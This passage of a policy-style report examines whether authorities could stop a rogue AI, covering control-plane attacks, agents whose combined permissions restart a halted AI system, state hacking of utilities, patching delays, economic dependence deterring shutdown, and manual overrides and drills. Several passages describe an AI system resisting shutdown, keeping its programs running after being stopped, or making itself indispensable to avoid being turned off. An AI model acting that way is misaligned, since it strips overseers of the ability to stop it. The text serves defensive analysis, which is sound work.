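Criminals already attack systems of this kind. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, ransomware gangs in 2025 targeted their victims' backups, login services, and the software that manages virtual machines. A gang could stop all of a victim's virtual machines at once by attacking the storage beneath them. A victim that has also lost its backups has to pay the ransom or rebuild its systems.

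An AI system that took over a cloud company's control plane could do the same to the defender's programs. It could also keep its own programs running after the company tried to stop them.

### Compute-sovereignty capture

A state might lose control of its computers even if nobody breaks in. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, use that term for a situation in which the civilian authorities can no longer do something essential, such as stopping an AI system, and have no independent way to regain the ability. They keep their legal powers and may still own the machines. Sahoo and Shenk say that the authorities have effective control only if they can:

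1. get an accurate enough picture of what is running
2. give an order that the system accepts as genuine
3. have it carried out in time
4. check the result with evidence that doesn't come only from the system itself.

One concern is AI agents that run data centres, especially for the armed forces. Each agent has a narrow job and may pass its own safety test, but the agents' combined permissions can give them a power that nobody intended. This could happen by accident, because sensible rules conflict, or because the agents resist being stopped. People could also misuse the control plane, the software layer used to manage the data centre.

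The accidental version is plausible because control planes commonly restore whatever they have been set to run. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines, keeps a description of what should be running and corrects any departure from it. If an official halts a program but does not change that description, Kubernetes may restart the program, as it would after a crash. An order to stop a program therefore has to apply to every agent that can restart it.

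In Sahoo and Shenk's worked example, the government has lawfully stopped a dangerous AI system on a military network. Five agents continue to handle planning, program scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and the availability of essential services. From the normal starting state, none of them can undo the stop alone. But the scheduling agent may prepare a standby copy of anything it classifies as critical, and the agent that keeps services available may start that copy. The government's order doesn't cover the copy, which didn't exist when the order was issued. Three agents can also act together to make the system treat the order as invalid.

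Five agents can form 31 groups, counting each agent alone as a group, and 10 of these groups can restart the stopped system. The agents' emergency powers have four parts, each approved by a different office. No part is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are.

Checking each agent on its own, starting from the normal state, would miss the problem. Inspectors could check all 31 groups of agents in this example, but 20 agents would form more than a million groups. Past events also matter, because the route needs two agents instead of three if an earlier audit has left a warning on the account of the official who ordered the stop.

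Sahoo and Shenk compare several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Result in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and logins that the agents cannot affect | Officials can see the system and stop it again, but it can restart each time | A second set of equipment and accounts to maintain |
| The same, plus removing the permission to restart programs, no later than the stop | The system stays off | Harmless services that crash do not restart automatically either |
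| A final stop that the agents cannot cancel | The system never restarts, if the stop also covers its successors and the software refuses any restart it cannot check | Some legitimate restarts come too late, and programs of unknown origin cannot run |
| Civilian approval before a program counts as critical | No restart, unless the program already counted as critical | One approval for each new defence program that needs priority |

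Sahoo and Shenk derived these results by hand from one invented design and ran no experiments. Their agents follow fixed rules and do not learn or plan. The example therefore proves that separate safety tests can miss this kind of failure, but not that any real data centre has the fault. In the closest incident they mention, the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI could still turn the agents off.

Even partial failures of this kind would hurt the defender. In the earlier example, the defender with restricted AI had a removal rate of 3% a day. If control planes restored half of the chips the defender shut down, that rate would fall to 1.5%. An opponent growing by 2.3% a day would then keep growing.

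### Volt Typhoon's access to utilities

Hackers working for a state have already spent years inside the networks of American power and water companies. According to Bamber and Shelley's *Major Cyber Incident* (2026), Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group whose router botnet the FBI cleaned up in 2023, began breaking into infrastructure in Guam and the mainland United States in mid-2021. Its targets include energy, water, transport and communications. CISA, NSA and the FBI judge that the hackers want to be ready for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). China denies any involvement.

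One victim was a small utility that supplies electricity and water to two towns in Massachusetts. The FBI phoned its assistant general manager in November 2023 to tell him of the suspected breach, the news site The Record reported. The hackers had probably been in the utility's office network since February, for more than 300 days, according to ITPro's *300 days under the radar*. The utility then redesigned its network to remove any access they still had.

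The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes Rob Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, saying there are compromised sites "we will never find". He thinks several of the largest electricity companies can detect and remove Volt Typhoon, but that many water companies will never be able to. Dragos also found that in 2025 the hackers went beyond copying office data and interacted directly with devices connected to the networks that control physical equipment.

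Taking down Volt Typhoon's botnet did not stop the group for long. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation that also reached Energy Department facilities. The group got into hundreds of infrastructure networks through a frequently changing set of hijacked devices, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). In August 2026, federal authorities disrupted a years-long China-backed campaign against the Energy Department and power companies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

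The government agencies that would have to act against an opponent are also vulnerable to hacking. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported in December 2026 that American officials believed intruders had used an AI-powered hacking framework called ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. An opponent that could read the relevant FBI files might learn which of its machines the agency had found.

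Volt Typhoon's record is strong evidence that an opponent can stay inside a power company's networks for years, but weaker evidence that the opponent could stop the company from cutting off a data centre. An intruder may need to control only a few switches to cause a blackout, but keeping a building powered against the company's wishes would require blocking every way of disconnecting it, including an engineer doing it by hand. The greater danger is probably that the opponent would cut power to a city, or to the data centres running the defender's own AI.

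### The patching gap

Intruders often get in through known software flaws that the owner has not yet fixed. The latest yearly breach report from Verizon, an American telecoms company, found that exploiting flaws was a more common way in than using stolen passwords, for the first time in the report's 19 years (summarised in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

Verizon's 2024 report found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Attackers needed an average of only five days to start exploiting a flaw after its disclosure. The situation has since become worse on several measures:

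| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days (previous report) | 43 days |
| Known exploited flaws that organisations fixed fully | 38% (previous report) | 26% |
| Cases of such flaws still open after 28 days | 27% (2024) | 35% (2025) |
| Average time from the release of a fix to the first attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |

The 43-day figure and the older 55-day figure may not measure the same thing, so they don't prove that repairs have become faster since 2024.

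Most of the decline seems to come from the number of flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses data that the security company Qualys gave to Verizon. Organisations closed more cases than ever before, and the median time from detection to closure was still nine days for the cases they closed. But the total number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

The negative number in the last row means that attackers typically struck about a week before a fix existed. Kutscher gives this estimate, and the 2018 figure comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Installing every fix on the day of its release would not have prevented these attacks, so owners also have to notice intruders and limit what they can reach. Kutscher warns that one type of malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many companies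 keep their network logs for only 90 days.

Verizon's latest data end in October 2025, before AI greatly expanded the search for new flaws. Abbasi wants software to test and install many fixes without waiting for human approval. Qualys sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but faster repairs would clearly help. They would also require a company to give automated systems more power to change and restart its equipment, and those permissions could combine dangerously in the way Sahoo and Shenk describe.

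### Dependence that deters shutdown

A defender can also lose a point of control because using it would now cause too much harm. If hospitals, banks and the army all rely on an AI system, officials may hesitate to turn it off even when they have the legal power and a working switch.

This hesitation can be put into a simple formula. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, D the damage it would do in that case, and C the cost of turning it off. If officials only want to keep expected losses low, they should act when

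p × D > C.

Suppose an AI system could do $100 billion in damage unless officials shut it down for a week. If the shutdown costs $1 billion, they should act once they think the danger is more than 1% likely. If the economy comes to depend on the system and the same shutdown costs $20 billion, they should wait until the probability passes 20%. The system can spread while they gather that much evidence. A rogue AI could therefore protect itself by doing useful work for a few years.

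The government may depend on the same companies it would have to give orders to. Rough (2025) notes in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google host American national security work under commercial contracts, and worries that the terms of those contracts could take priority over the government's needs. Sahoo and Shenk add that companies paid to keep services available have a reason to restart them automatically, and recommend that contracts give priority to a lawful stop.

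The Fable 5 order is the closest thing to a real test of whether dependence deters a shutdown. Many businesses were using the model, but their dependence did not prevent a shutdown. However, officials lifted the order within three weeks, and many customers could switch to another company's model in the meantime. A shutdown would be much harder if several essential services had no substitute for the model they used.

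It may be impossible to predict how much damage a shutdown would do. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, because small failures combine in unforeseeable ways. Turning off an AI system that many others rely on could set off such a chain of failures. Jackson also cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

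He argues that countries that can withstand AI failures could end up ahead of those that adopted AI first, because they would lose less of its benefit to accidents. If he is right, keeping a substitute for an important AI system makes economic sense even if the system never turns hostile.

### Manual overrides, backups and drills

Manual control has worked in a real attack. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took up to six hours. The hackers had also damaged the control equipment, so the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. They could do this because their old equipment still had manual switches and they had enough staff who knew how to use them. A company that removes the switches or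 cuts those staff to save money loses this fallback.

Data centre staff can disconnect the power by hand even if an intruder has taken over the control plane. But they can do this only at their own site, and another data centre's control plane may start the same program. Officials therefore need to know everywhere the program can run. Even OpenAI, searching its own systems after the Hugging Face intrusion, missed one version of its model for several days.

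Offline backups have also proved useful. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped almost all the servers that managed logins at the Danish shipping company Maersk. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Maersk used it to rebuild its network in about ten days, but the attack still cost the company up to $300 million. Kutscher recommends separating backups from a company's normal login system and storing them in a form that nobody can alter. The owner has to pay for the extra storage and practise restoring the backups, and will lose any data newer than the last backup when restoring.

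Much less evidence supports giving a separate authority the power to order a final stop. Sahoo and Shenk tested the idea only in their worked example, and they warn that such safeguards could concentrate power in emergency committees or make a network less resilient under attack. An intruder who stole the authority's credentials could also shut down the defender's own systems. Requiring two officials with separate credentials would reduce this risk but slow urgent orders.

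Governments have practised some of these measures. In November 2018 DARPA, the American military research agency, had engineers and utility workers restart a small grid on Plum Island, near New York, while another team attacked it. The exercise tested people and real equipment together, which discussions among officials, such as RAND's robot insurgency exercise, cannot do.

A similar drill for AI would turn off an important system for an hour, check whether it stayed off and record what else stopped working. Four drills a year would keep the system offline about 0.05% of the time. They would also give officials a first estimate of C, the cost of a shutdown, though an hour-long test could miss problems that take several days to appear.
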